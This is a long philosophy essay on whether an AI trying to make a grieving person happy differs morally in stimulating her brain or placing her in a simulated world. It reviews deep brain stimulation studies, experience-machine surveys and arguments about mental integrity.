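The woman wanted the stimulation intensely and got some pleasure from it, but few people would call her happy, because she was in a bad emotional condition even while she felt pleasure. Ana's case rules out this combination by stipulating that Ana gets both kinds of happiness.

"How Happy Is Too Happy?", a 2012 medical paper, describes another patient, who asked for a higher setting on the stimulator in his nucleus accumbens. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* discusses the paper and whether the doctors or the patient should decide the level. Changing the setting at this site can turn a healthy good mood into mania. Since mania can feel wonderful, a patient's request for more current isn't good evidence that more would be good for them.

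The clearest case of direct happiness comes from *Cingulum stimulation enhances positive affect and anxiolysis to facilitate awake craniotomy* (Bijanki, Manns and Inman, 2019). A 23-year-old woman had electrodes in her brain so that doctors could find where her epileptic seizures started. The researchers stimulated several places for five seconds at a time, and most had no effect on her mood. But when they stimulated the cingulum bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that connects several regions involved in emotion, she immediately smiled and laughed. She felt an urge to laugh, which turned into a pleasant, relaxed feeling after a few seconds. Stronger currents made the experience more intense, and at the highest settings she said, "Wow, everyone should have this." Nothing happened when the researchers only pretended to stimulate her.

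At a low current at a neighbouring site, she reported feeling "high" without smiling or laughing. This counts against the objection that, when she did laugh, her happiness was indirect because she was just responding to the experience of laughing.

The researchers also kept the current on for 33 minutes. She was anxious at first, then euphoric, then happy and relaxed. She joked with people and her thinking stayed normal, though she was preoccupied with the brain surgery she needed. During the awake operation, the stimulation calmed her so much that the doctors stopped her intravenous anxiety drugs. This is close to what the AI would do for Ana by the direct route, because the woman knew what she was facing and felt fine anyway, though it doesn't settle whether such a mood is really one's own.

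Two other patients with electrodes in nearly the same place had similar reactions. The reports come from only three people, all with epilepsy, and several of the researchers have applied for a patent on the method. Still, craving alone doesn't easily explain the reports, since the woman described contentment and wasn't working to get anything.

### Stimulation for depression

Ana needs a change in her emotional condition that lasts for months or years, not just a half hour of contentment. The closest evidence comes from deep brain stimulation for depression, in which surgeons implant electrodes for long-term use in people who haven't responded to other treatments.

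Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg (2025), in *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression*, cite a meta-analysis in which half of 275 patients counted as long-term responders. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Treatment-Resistant Psychiatric Disorders* (2025) reports an average improvement of about 47% on depression scales. But much of the long-term evidence comes from open-label studies, where patients know the device is on, so hope and extra attention from doctors may explain part of the improvement.

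Controlled trials have been less encouraging. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 10 of 25 patients improved significantly, and an open-label study in which more than 80% responded after six months of stimulation at a different site. Two larger trials then stopped early because interim analyses found no significant difference between active stimulation and the control. Figee and colleagues still think the treatment works, though no regulator has approved it for depression. They point to two newer trials, TRANSCEND in the United States and FORESEE III in Europe. FORESEE III stimulates the medial forebrain bundle, a site that rats will press a lever especially vigorously to stimulate.

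Closed-loop stimulators are a better model of a benevolent AI than ordinary ones because they adjust to how the patient is doing from moment to moment. Doctors first put temporary electrodes in several parts of the brain to learn which activity goes with the patient's symptoms and where stimulation helps. The device then monitors that activity and adjusts the current in response. *Next-Generation Neuromodulation for Anxiety* (2026) describes a system for depression that responds to activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion.

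There is little evidence so far on how well closed-loop stimulation works. *The neuroanatomy and connectivity of the ventral striatum and ventral capsule area* (2026) cites a case report on one patient as evidence of its potential. One success shows that the method is feasible, but not how often it would work or whether it is better than continuous stimulation. The same paper reports that randomised trials of deep brain stimulation for depression have yet to show a consistent benefit.

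Even a successful trial would show only that stimulation relieves depression. Depression scales measure symptoms such as low mood and poor sleep, so a patient's score could halve without the patient becoming happy.

### Whether the feeling lasts

Happiness from stimulation might fade, as happiness from changes in people's lives often does. *Wireheading Done Right*, a blog essay in favour of careful wireheading, attributes this adaptation to feedback in the brain. Drugs that produce euphoria set off two kinds of feedback, one that makes each use less effective than the last and another that leaves the user feeling worse afterwards than before.

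Opponent-process theory describes how this could happen. As Robinson and Berridge explain it, a drug starts a pleasant process, and the brain responds with an unpleasant one that pulls the person's mood back towards normal. With repeated use, the pleasant process stays the same while the unpleasant one gets stronger and lasts longer. Suppose that stimulation adds 10 units to Ana's mood and the opposing process takes away 2, so she feels 8 units better. If the opposing process grows to 9, she feels only 1 unit better. When the stimulation stops, she will be 9 units below her usual mood until the opposing process dies down. The AI could turn up the current, but that might make the opposing process stronger.

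Robinson and Berridge doubt that avoiding withdrawal is the main cause of addiction, since people often relapse when they aren't in distress. But the opposing process may still be real, so Ana's happiness could fade.

*Wireheading Done Right* claims that electrodes in the nucleus accumbens avoid both kinds of feedback and that the bliss doesn't seem to diminish over time. Olds's rats appear to support this, because those allowed to stimulate themselves for an hour a day usually kept pressing at the same rate for as many months as he tested them. But the rate of pressing measures how much a rat wants the stimulation. Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of some people more sensitive, so they want the drug more and more even if they like it no more than before, or less. A rat could likewise press as fast as ever while getting less and less pleasure.

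At some sites even the wanting wore off. One of Olds's rats, with an electrode in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it could press all day. A rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. So results from one site are weak evidence of how quickly an animal would adapt at another.

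The evidence about pleasant feelings in people covers only minutes. The woman with the cingulum electrode was calm during her 33 minutes of stimulation, but after the short tests the feeling faded within seconds of the current stopping. To keep Ana happy this way, the AI would have to keep stimulating her, and no study described here shows that someone would still feel happy after a year of it. Patients who respond to stimulation for depression suggest that some benefits last, though a person can stop being depressed without feeling good all the time.

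Researchers have produced pleasant feelings by stimulating people's brains, and in at least one case the result looked like happiness. This evidence falls far short of showing that an AI could give Ana more good feeling this way than by any other means for the rest of her life. The thought experiment has to assume that the AI could increase liking without causing craving, prevent or outpace adaptation, and do both without damaging her ability to think.

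### Addiction and self-neglect

The case of the woman with the thalamic electrode is a good argument against letting people control their own stimulation. She wanted more and more of it, and nobody stopped her for long. Direct happiness doesn't have to work this way. An AI could choose the level itself and keep Ana's mood steady whatever she did, so she would have no reason to seek another dose. If it acted only on liking, she might feel content and still get up, eat and phone her friends. The woman with the cingulum electrode could hold a conversation and take cognitive tests while the current was on.

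Self-neglect could also have a cause other than craving. *Sparking Joy* (Bobker, 2019) quotes Kelly Bijanki telling an interviewer that emotions evolved to give us a shortcut for telling what is good and bad for us. Unvarying bliss would take that shortcut away, so Ana might neglect herself without being addicted to anything. In that case, more precise electrodes wouldn't help.

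## Whether happiness in a simulated world is as good for a person

If the AI put Ana in a simulated world, it would not need to find the right circuits for pleasure, because her own emotions would respond to what she experienced there. But she would be happy about something that isn't true, and many people think that makes the happiness worth less to her. The best-known argument for this view uses Nozick's experience machine.

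### Nozick's reasons for refusing

Nozick gave three reasons in 1974 for not plugging into the experience machine. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone who had been in the tank for years was courageous, kind or witty. Finally, the machine limits them to a world that people have made, so any contact with a deeper reality would only be simulated.

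The first of these applies fully to the world the AI would make for Ana, because she wants to talk to her brother and the simulation gives her only the experience of talking to him. The point about character depends on how the simulation works. Nozick's users choose their experiences two years at a time, so little that happens in the tank seems to be up to them. If the AI's simulation responded to what Ana did, she could comfort her brother when he sounded low, and it is hard to deny that she would be acting kindly, even though nobody needed comforting. The point about a man-made world will matter more to some people than to others. A physicist, for example, would spend her life in the simulation studying the AI's software while believing she was studying nature.

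Nozick didn't object to short visits to the machine. He thought people might learn something from it or come out changed for the better, and that its pleasures could be acceptable in small amounts. So his reasons count against Ana living in the simulation, but not against her spending an hour there.

### From refusing to being worse off

A person can refuse to plug in without thinking that it would be bad for them. A mother of small children might refuse because they need her, while admitting that she would be happier in the tank. Buscicchi points out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* that even a hedonistic utilitarian has a reason to refuse. They might persuade two other people to plug in by staying out, and would prefer this because two blissful lives are better than one. Nozick tried to exclude reasons like these by supposing that everyone else could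 plug in too. In 1989 he also made the question more precise by asking whether life in the machine would be the best life, or tie for best.

Readers disagree about what argument Nozick was making. Feldman (2011), in *What we learn from the experience machine*, suggests that the passage may work as a kind of Rorschach test. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out what may be the best version of the argument against hedonism. Slightly simplified, it has five premises:

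1. A life in the machine would feel much better than a life in reality.
2. The vast majority of reasonable people would choose reality anyway, even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others.
3. The best explanation for this is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation for that is that contact with reality is good for a person in itself.
5. If hedonism is true, nothing is good for a person in itself except how their life feels.

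If all five premises are true, it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false. The argument isn't meant as a proof, because the third and fourth premises are only about which explanation is best.

The fourth premise infers what is good for people from what they care about. As Yudkowsky's refusal of the discovery pill showed, a hedonist can agree that someone wants real achievements but deny that they benefit from having them. Buscicchi similarly argues that although most people value wealth, it doesn't follow that anyone who doesn't is making a mistake.

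Nozick had a better argument for this step, which asks what we would wish for our children. He imagined someone who is proud of their art and happy in their family, but whose critics only pretend to admire the work, whose seemingly faithful partner is having affairs, and whose seemingly loving children detest them. The person never finds out. Few of us would call this a wonderful life just because it feels good from the inside. When we wish something for a child, we are usually thinking of what would be good for the child, so this judgement is closer to a judgement about wellbeing than a decision about whether to plug in is. A hedonist can still reply that we recoil because people in ordinary life tend to discover such deceptions and suffer for it.

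### Why people say no

The second and third premises are partly claims about what people would choose and why, and researchers have tested them. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed students in four first-year marketing and philosophy classes, giving each student one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (84%) preferred reality.

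Weijers also asked students to explain their choice. According to Buscicchi's summary, about a third of those who refused rejected some part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Another 9% thought it would be depressing to come out every two years, a reason a hedonist could give. Some said they had responsibilities to other people. Weijers attributed a further 10% to overactive imagination because they found the machine scary or unnatural, but Buscicchi objects that calling it unnatural is close to one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. Weijers acknowledges that the students may have made up their explanations afterwards.

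Philosophers don't seem to do much better. Buscicchi reports a 2018 study by Guido Löhr in which 46% of the philosophers who chose reality showed failures of imagination like these, compared with 39% of laypeople.

Some people may refuse a simulated life only because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard tested for this bias by reversing the choice. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door and tells you that your whole life has been a computer program because somebody plugged your brain in by mistake. He then asks whether you want to be unplugged.

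De Brigard gave different versions to groups of 24 students. In one, their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 87% chose to stay in the machine. In another, they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and half chose to stay. Buscicchi and Weijers both compare the 13% who left for prison with the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine. But the comparison is little evidence about status quo bias, because almost anyone would rather avoid prison. The Monaco result is also hard to interpret, since people might have left for the money.

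In a more useful version, students learned only that their real life was nothing like the one they knew. Weijers reports that 59% stayed. Basil Smith (2011) found that 71% stayed in a similar scenario, using a more varied group of people from two countries. The results suggest that many people care about both being in contact with reality and keeping what they have, though some may have left out of curiosity. If people cared about only one of these, nearly all of them should have made the same choice.

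Smith also noticed that leaving De Brigard's machine means losing everyone you know. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested how much this matters. He offered 140 Americans recruited online a place in a machine where they would meet improved versions of their favourite people but no real ones, and 42% thought they should accept. He told another 101 people that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own and couldn't be contacted. Of these, 68% thought they should accept. So a good part of what looks like attachment to reality may be attachment to particular people.

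The person Ana misses most is already out of reach, so someone in her position might find the simulation more attractive than the 84% figure suggests. Weijers also found that people who had felt depressed for more of the past week were more willing to plug in, but he tested many possible predictors without correcting for multiple comparisons, so this could be chance. Even if the link is real, it doesn't show whether depressed people judge the machine more or less clearly than others.

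These results weaken the argument, but they don't show that reality is worthless. *How the Experience Machine Works* (2011) objects that De Brigard's study rests on a misunderstanding of what is at stake, partly because it gets the relevant comparison wrong. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still attributes the refusals to factors such as status quo bias and risk aversion.

### Choosing for a stranger

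People may be less attached to the status quo when judging someone else's life. In Weijers's best-known scenario, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and won't remember choosing. Of 77 students asked what would be best for Boris himself, 55% chose the machine.

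An earlier run in 2011 gave a similar result, with 60% of 124 students choosing the machine. In that version, people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, whereas in the later one they only felt as though they did. Students might have cared about this, but the difference between the two results is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Weijers concluded that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) suggests instead that a student might choose the machine for Boris because he is much happier there, while still thinking that reality is good for him, just not good enough to make up for the lost pleasure. The same trade-off would explain why so many more of De Brigard's students left for Monaco than for prison.

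Rowland's explanation fits the way people make other choices. Someone who leaves a job they love for one that pays twice as much hasn't shown that they care only about money. If this is right, surveys that offer more pleasure in the machine can show roughly how much people value reality, but not that they place no value on it.

### The machine and the pill

Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill. According to Buscicchi, 29% of people accepted the machine and 53% the pill. The pill makes life feel much better but doesn't change what a person perceives, so it is close to direct happiness. Ana could take it and still know that her brother was dead, go to work and see her friends.

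The pill, which left people in touch with the world, was more popular than the machine that gives them a false world to respond to. This counts against the idea that an AI may cheer people up by showing them things but must never do it by acting on their neurons. If most people felt that way, they should have liked the pill less than the machine.

But the pill differs from the machine in other ways. Taking a pill is more familiar than floating in a tank, and it doesn't require people to leave their families. Buscicchi adds that a person who refuses the pill gives up pleasure to keep feelings that suit their situation, rather than to stay in contact with reality. To find out which difference matters, researchers could offer people a pill that produces a simulated world and a machine that only improves their mood.

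Another experiment suggests that support for direct happiness depends on what else people get to keep. Inglis (2021) described a machine that gives constant, heroin-like pleasure without any virtual world, and asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being was plugged into one. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future that we should want to bring about. This question differs from asking whether you would take a pill, and some people may have objected to everyone being plugged in. Still, majority support for the pill and almost none for the machine make sense if people would accept a better mood but wouldn't give up everything else for it.

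### Whether we only learned to care about reality

A hedonist could accept that people care about reality for its own sake and still reject the fourth premise, by explaining how they came to care about it. Matthew Silverstein (2000) argued that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires. On this view, we came to want contact with reality because it usually led to pleasure, and we still want it even when the machine would please us more. Our refusal to enter the machine would then be evidence that contact with reality has tended to please us, not that it is good in itself.

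Buscicchi thinks the argument relies on the claim that people are ultimately motivated only by pleasure. The machine looks like a counterexample, because most people turn down the option that they know would feel better. Silverstein has to say that they refuse out of an unconscious desire for pleasure, and it is unclear what could count as evidence against this.

A more modest version is plausible, in which some people refuse the machine to avoid the few moments of distress between choosing and plugging in. Nozick told readers to ignore those moments, but some people avoid the dentist because of short-term distress even when they know they should ignore it. This doesn't explain why people would object to a stranger plugging in, since the distress wouldn't be theirs.

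The origin of a desire also doesn't settle whether its object is good for us. But Silverstein's account can offer a rival explanation of why people value reality, so their valuing it isn't strong evidence by itself that it is good for them.

Weijers mentions another response, Feldman's "truth-adjusted" hedonism, which gives up the claim that only the feeling counts. Pleasure is still the only thing that is good for a person, but pleasure taken in something true is worth more. The deceived artist's pleasure in being admired would then be worth less than pleasure in a real success. Many hedonists will feel that this indirectly makes contact with reality a good, since two lives that feel the same can differ in how good they are.

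Some philosophers worry more about whether the user would remain the same person than about whether the simulated world is real. The machine has to make people forget that they plugged in, and Christopher Belshaw (2014) argued that it would have to change them much more than this for an ordinary person to find it natural to climb mountains and write like Proust. Buscicchi replies that readers should assume the user remains the same person. In Ana's case, the AI would have to remove her memories of her brother's death, the funeral and months of grief. That is less drastic than giving her Proust's talent, and most people would say she was still Ana. But she would lose part of her life that she might not want to lose, and direct happiness doesn't have this drawback.

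### Two lives that feel the same

Lin (2016), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, defends an argument that doesn't ask what anyone would choose. Imagine two lives that feel identical from beginning to end. One person lives in reality and the other in an experience machine. Lin argues that:

1. The life in reality is better for the person living it.
2. If hedonism is true, it isn't better.
3. So hedonism is false.

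In Lin's comparison, nobody has to give up the life they are used to, so status quo bias shouldn't affect our judgment. The machine can't break down either, because the two lives are stipulated to contain the same experiences. Roger Crisp, himself a hedonist, had described a similar pair of lives in 2006. Lin thinks the argument gives us some reason to reject hedonism, but not a decisive one.

Rowland tested a comparison of this kind. He rewrote the story of Boris so that Boris would be equally happy in reality and in the machine, and gave it to 81 people online. Seventy-three said he should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

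Buscicchi thinks the study is severely flawed because it didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland has a good reply. He asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. If many had been indifferent, their answers should also have split roughly evenly between the two lives.

Weijers and Nicholls have a more serious objection, which they call the "freebie" problem. If two lives are equally happy and only one has contact with reality, anyone who isn't certain of hedonism should choose that one. Suppose you are 95% sure that hedonism is true. Both lives contain 7 units of happiness, and if hedonism is false, contact with reality is worth another 2. The machine life has an expected value of 7, and the real life has 7 + 0.05 × 2 = 7.1. You should choose the real life even though you think the two are probably equal. So most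 people could choose reality without thinking that hedonism is false.

This is a problem for Rowland's survey, which asked what Boris should choose, but less of one for Lin, whose premise is that the real life is better. Someone who is 95% sure of hedonism should choose reality and still say that it probably isn't better. Most of Rowland's subjects also explained their choice by saying that reality matters in itself, which doesn't sound like hedging. But people may not separate "better" from "the one I'd pick", and Weijers and Nicholls think the two are nearly equivalent in most cases.

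Their proposed test would describe a very happy life in a machine and a slightly happy one in reality, and ask people to rate each from 1 to 10. This forces people to weigh pleasure against reality and lets them give both lives the same score. But it has the problem Rowland found in Weijers's earlier scenario. Someone who values reality but values pleasure more would score the machine life higher, and look like a hedonist.

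Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer doubt comparisons like these for another reason. People may prefer a real life on moral grounds, because it usually does some good in the world and a machine life doesn't, and mistake that preference for a judgement about wellbeing. Rowland told people to ignore the effects on others, but they may not have managed to.

Lin's modest conclusion seems right. Most people think that, all else equal, it is better to be in touch with reality, and none of the hedonist replies fully explains this judgment away. The replies do show that the judgment is weak evidence about how much reality matters.

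The freebie problem also implies that an AI should prefer to make Ana happy in a way that keeps her in contact with the world, unless it is certain of hedonism. All four routes make her equally happy, so even an AI that was 95% sure of hedonism would have no more reason than Boris to give up a possible extra good for nothing. The argument doesn't apply if the simulation would make her much happier, because the AI would then have to weigh the extra happiness against the possible good of contact with the world.

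### Whether virtual things are real

The assumption so far has been that a simulated life is out of touch with reality. Nozick set aside whether the machine's experiences could themselves make up a real world, but the philosopher David Chalmers takes up the question in his 2022 book *Reality+* and argues that virtual things are real. A virtual table is a digital object made of bits, much as an ordinary table is made of atoms, and it can affect other things. Someone who builds a virtual house has really built something. Chalmers concludes that a life in a virtual world can be a good one. He also points out that Nozick's machine follows a program set in advance, whereas people in a virtual world can make their own choices.

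A virtual thing can be real without being the kind of thing it looks like. A virtual calculator is a real calculator because it can add numbers, but a virtual cat isn't a cat. So Chalmers's claim doesn't settle whether Ana's simulated brother gives her what she had with her real one.

If the simulation has no mind, the voice on the phone is still real in Chalmers's sense, because the computer really produces it. But nobody is listening to Ana or pleased to hear from her, and a friendship takes two people. She is in the position of Nozick's deceived parent, except that nobody is secretly hostile to her. The AI may care about her, but she doesn't know that it exists, let alone that she is talking to it.

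The AI might instead give the simulated brother a mind. Chalmers thinks a digital mind could be conscious, and if he is right, someone would really love Ana and enjoy her calls. She would have a real relationship, though with a new person made to resemble her brother. Her belief that her brother is alive would still be false unless a copy of him counted as him, which most people would doubt. The AI would also have to consider the good of the person it had created to cheer Ana up.

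A virtual world is different if Ana shares it with real people. Suppose she and her friends put on headsets every evening and explore a city that exists only on a server. Ana knows where she is and who she is talking to, and when a friend makes her laugh, the joke really came from that friend. De Brigard cites the virtual world Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment, as evidence that simulated experiences can matter to people. But other people control most of the characters that users meet there, so Second Life is better evidence that people value real relationships and activities in an unusual place.

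Nozick thought a shared machine would still be objectionable, though perhaps less so, but he imagined one that gave everyone a coordinated piece of the same illusion. Ana's case is different because her friends decide what to say, and she hears it. Only one of Nozick's reasons for refusing clearly still applies, the one about a man-made world, and as long as Ana can leave, it applies no more to the city on the server than to a board game.

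### Comparing indirect and direct happiness

According to hedonism, the simulated brother, the shared world and direct happiness are equally good for Ana if they feel equally good, though Mill could prefer either simulation to direct happiness for the quality of its pleasures. Feldman's truth-adjusted version seems to favour direct happiness over the simulated brother, because in that simulation Ana is pleased about something false. If the AI acts on her brain instead, she can be pleased with how she feels, and she does feel that way.

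Desire theory gives no general ranking, since neither method brings Ana's brother back. If she also wants not to be deceived, direct happiness is better for her. If she longs to hear his voice again, even an imitation of it, the simulation satisfies a desire that direct happiness doesn't. As Buscicchi notes, desire theory implies that Nozick's machine would be good for the people who want to plug in. This challenges the common claim that the theory escapes Nozick's objection because most of us want to live in reality. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, also questions this claim.

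Buscicchi describes a variant on which a person is better off if they *believe* they are getting what they want, whether or not they are. On this variant, the simulated brother is clearly better for Ana than direct happiness, because in the simulation she believes that her strongest desire has come true, while if the AI only changes her mood, she knows that it hasn't. But the variant also implies that Nozick's deceived parent loses nothing by being deceived, and the same implication made people doubt hedonism.

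According to objective-list theories that count knowledge as a good, the simulated brother is worse for Ana than direct happiness. The shared virtual world is better for her than direct happiness, because she gets the same pleasure along with real company and isn't mistaken about anything important. A rule that allowed the AI to work through Ana's senses but never on her brain would forbid direct happiness and permit both simulations, including the simulated brother, which these theories rank as the worst of the three options for her.

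## Whether acting on the brain differs morally from acting through the senses

A rule against acting on Ana's brain could be right even if it sometimes leaves her with the worse option. Slipping a drug into someone's coffee can wrong them even if it does them good, and acting on Ana's brain might wrong her in a way that showing her things doesn't. If so, we should be able to explain the difference.

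### Two meanings of "direct"

When people call an intervention direct, they may be talking about its route. An electrode or a drug physically enters the brain, whereas a picture or a voice gets there through the eyes or ears. Or they may be talking about how the feeling arises. Some feelings are responses to an experience, as when Ana laughs at a joke, and others just arise. The route can vary separately from the way the feeling arises, which gives four kinds of case:

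| | The feeling just arises | The feeling is a response to an experience |
|---|---|---|
| The means physically enters the brain | An electrode in a pleasure region makes Ana feel content | An electrode in her visual cortex makes her see her brother walk in, and she is delighted |
| The means passes through the senses | A scent lifts her mood, though she isn't pleased about the smell or anything else | A headset shows her brother walking in, and she is delighted |

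The electrode in Ana's visual cortex produces indirect happiness, as Nozick's machine does. The scent is harder to place. Ana smells it, but she isn't happy about the smell, and her mood would lift even if she paid no attention to it. If the scent worked by entering her blood through her lungs, it would be an airborne drug and belong in the top row.

Neuroethicists usually classify an intervention by whether it acts on the brain or through the senses, and they use "indirect" more widely. Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*, count education and talk therapy as indirect and brain stimulation as direct. In this sense, a friend who explains to Ana that she couldn't have prevented her brother's death is acting indirectly, and so is an AI that makes her believe he is alive. A distinction that groups these two together probably doesn't separate right from wrong.

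### The parity principle

According to the philosopher Neil Levy's parity principle, which Focquaert and Schermer quote, we should treat internal and external interventions alike unless we can find an ethically relevant difference between them. The legal scholar Hank Greely doubts that there is one. He sees no qualitative difference between changing a criminal's brain with safe and effective drugs or surgery and changing it through punishment or therapy.

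Electrodes change the brain, but so does everything that changes a mood, so this fact alone doesn't set electrodes apart morally. In a comment published with a reply by Focquaert and Schermer, the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz explains that every change in a person's mind is also a change in their brain, so it makes no sense to say that therapy targets the mind while a drug targets the brain. Focquaert and Schermer agree, and say that if talk therapy and medication both relieve someone's anxiety, the resulting changes in the brain may be the same.

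The parity principle is weaker than it may sound. Someone can accept it and still find a relevant difference between direct and indirect interventions, as Focquaert and Schermer do. The principle also doesn't settle how to resolve an inconsistency. If drugging Ana and deceiving her senses turn out to be morally equivalent, it could be permissible for the AI to do both, or wrong for it to do either.

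### Intrusion into the body

The most obvious difference between the two routes is that an electrode has to go into Ana's head. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, imagine a stranger who enters your bedroom while you sleep and injects you with a tiny amount of sterile saline. You notice no effect, but he has wronged you, and more seriously than if he had only entered the room. Similarly, an AI that put an electrode in Ana's brain without asking would wrong her even if it never switched it on.

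Most people would think switching it on was a further wrong. Douglas and Forsberg illustrate this with a well-meaning barista. In one case, she thinks a customer looks a little down and slips a mild antidepressant into his coffee, which lifts his mood for a few hours. In the other, she thinks he looks wheezy and slips in an asthma drug, which helps him breathe more easily. The two drugs intrude equally on his body, but giving the antidepressant seems worse, or at least wrong in a different way. A plausible explanation is that she has interfered with his mind as well as his body. Philosophers and lawyers call the right that would protect him from this a right to mental integrity.

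Bodily intrusion also matters less as technology improves. If the AI could lift Ana's mood from across the room with a harmless magnetic pulse, it would hardly be intruding on her body. People who objected to the electrode would probably still object to the pulse, so surgery can't have been their only objection.

### Douglas's prison

It is surprisingly hard to say what else they object to. In *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas (2018) imagines a prison superintendent who wants to stop prisoners attacking one another. She announces that she will release a visible, scentless spray into the corridors. The spray acts on the prisoners' brains to reduce extreme aggressive impulses. It is lawful, safe and effective. Douglas thinks most people would still find it objectionable, and more so than a spray that made prisoners with a virus less infectious.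 Both sprays enter the body in the same way and prevent a similar amount of harm, so again the difference seems to lie in the effect on the mind.

The superintendent of another prison gets the same result by painting the corridors a soothing green. Seeing the walls calms the prisoners subconsciously. Douglas finds this innocuous and addresses his argument to people who agree. They need to explain why the spray interferes with the prisoners' minds in a worse way than the paint does.

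Perhaps the superintendent is entitled to choose the colour of her walls but not to alter other people's brain chemistry. Bublitz and his co-author Reinhard Merkel, whom Douglas quotes, argue similarly that people may paint their houses and design their shops as they like, even though this changes visitors' minds, but that nobody normally has a comparable interest in secretly spraying others with the hormone oxytocin. Douglas asks why brain chemistry is off limits. If the reason is that brains are parts of bodies, this repeats the objection to bodily intrusion. If the reason is the way the spray changes minds, we still need to know what is wrong with changing them that way, and the answer would presumably apply to everyone, not just prison superintendents.

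Even if this explanation worked for people, it would give the AI less freedom than it gives a shopkeeper. A shopkeeper has her own reasons for choosing a colour for her own shop, and the effect on her customers' mood may be a side effect. An AI that changes what Ana sees in order to change how she feels may have no interest of its own to weigh against her interest in running her own emotional life.

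A more popular explanation is that the spray bypasses the prisoners' reason. If the superintendent had held classes where prisoners read literature that made them feel for the victims of violence, any change would have come from their own thinking. Robert Sparrow argues that education treats people as equals, because educators must be ready to justify what they teach and might lose the argument, while someone who reshapes people with drugs acts on them as objects. These are good reasons to prefer the classes to the spray. But as Douglas points out, they don't favour the paint over the spray, because the colour green doesn't give anyone a reason to be calm either.

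The remaining difference is that the paint works through perception and the spray doesn't, and Douglas looks for a reason this should matter. It might make the paint more transparent, but the prisoners can see the spray too, and most of the calming process is hidden from them in both cases. Or it might make the paint easier to resist. A prisoner could avoid the paint by keeping his eyes shut all day, and the spray by wearing a gas mask. If he looks at the walls, he can't choose not to see green, and he can't directly stop the sight from calming him. Douglas stipulates that the paint and the spray are equally hard to resist, and finds that the spray still seems worse.

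This leaves three options, all of them awkward:

- The spray is no worse than the paint in what it does to the prisoners' minds. Then it is objectionable mainly as a bodily intrusion, and it is hard to see why it seems worse than the antiviral spray.
- The paint is as bad as the spray. Then many ordinary ways of steering people are suspect too, such as putting the healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria.
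- The spray is worse, but nobody can give a satisfying explanation of why.

Douglas isn't sure which of these is least bad. Readers have some reason to distrust the feeling that creates the puzzle. In real life, drugs tend to be stronger than paint, harder to avoid and more likely to have side effects. Readers may find it hard to set this aside, just as some people who read about the experience machine couldn't stop worrying that it would break down.

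The same doubt applies to the feeling that the paint is innocent, because we are used to paint that has only a slight effect. Suppose a colour took away people's grief for good as soon as they saw it. Painting hospital corridors this colour would seem about as bad as putting a drug in the air. If that is right, the second option is less awkward than it looks. Influence through the senses can be as objectionable as equally powerful influence on the brain, and cafeteria layouts are harmless because their effect is weak.

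### Reason-sensitive influence

Douglas has since developed an account that doesn't depend on whether an influence acts on the brain directly or through the senses. In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas argues that everyone has a right against interference with their mind, much like their right against interference with their body. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), this right protects against actions that significantly alter a person's mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons for or against the alteration.

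Suppose a friend tells Ana that nothing she could have done would have saved her brother, and she feels less guilty. This is reason-sensitive influence, because it changes how she feels by giving her a consideration relevant to her guilt. She would have felt guiltier if the friend had told her that one phone call would have saved him, whereas a pill would have eased her guilt whichever she was told.

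On this account, the clearest violations are drugging people or stimulating their brains without consent, but some psychological influence counts too. Douglas's examples include subliminal images and loot boxes in computer games, which use random prizes to condition players to keep playing. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* proposes a related right, to form one's attitudes in light of reasons. This right would protect people even from advertising and nudges that offer no reasons.

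The pleasure electrode and the scent both change Ana's mood regardless of whether she has anything to be happy about. But her delight when her brother walks in depends on what she sees, whether the scene comes from a headset or an electrode in her visual cortex. She wouldn't have been delighted if a stranger had walked in. If Douglas is right, how the feeling arises matters more than whether the AI acts on her brain or her senses, and a rule that only keeps the AI out of Ana's brain prohibits the wrong set of interventions.

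Without the word "significantly", this account would imply that a café owner who played cheerful music violated her customers' rights. In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a short piece about the book, Douglas suggests that how wrong an interference is may depend on how important the altered mental states are. A state can be important because many others depend on it, or just because the person regards it as important, as with an attachment to a friend who died long ago. Ana's attachment to her brother is important in both ways, so an AI that weakened it would probably wrong her more than one that lifted her mood for an hour.

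Douglas is less sure about knock-on effects. He imagines slipping a mood-boosting drug into your coffee when you are feeling down. Over the next few days, partly because you are less gloomy, you develop a passion for model trains. It isn't clear whether the new passion makes the interference worse. The question matters for Ana because grief affects much of what a person does. If the AI ended hers, she might give away her brother's things or skip the anniversary of his death, and it is hard to believe that these changes wouldn't matter morally.

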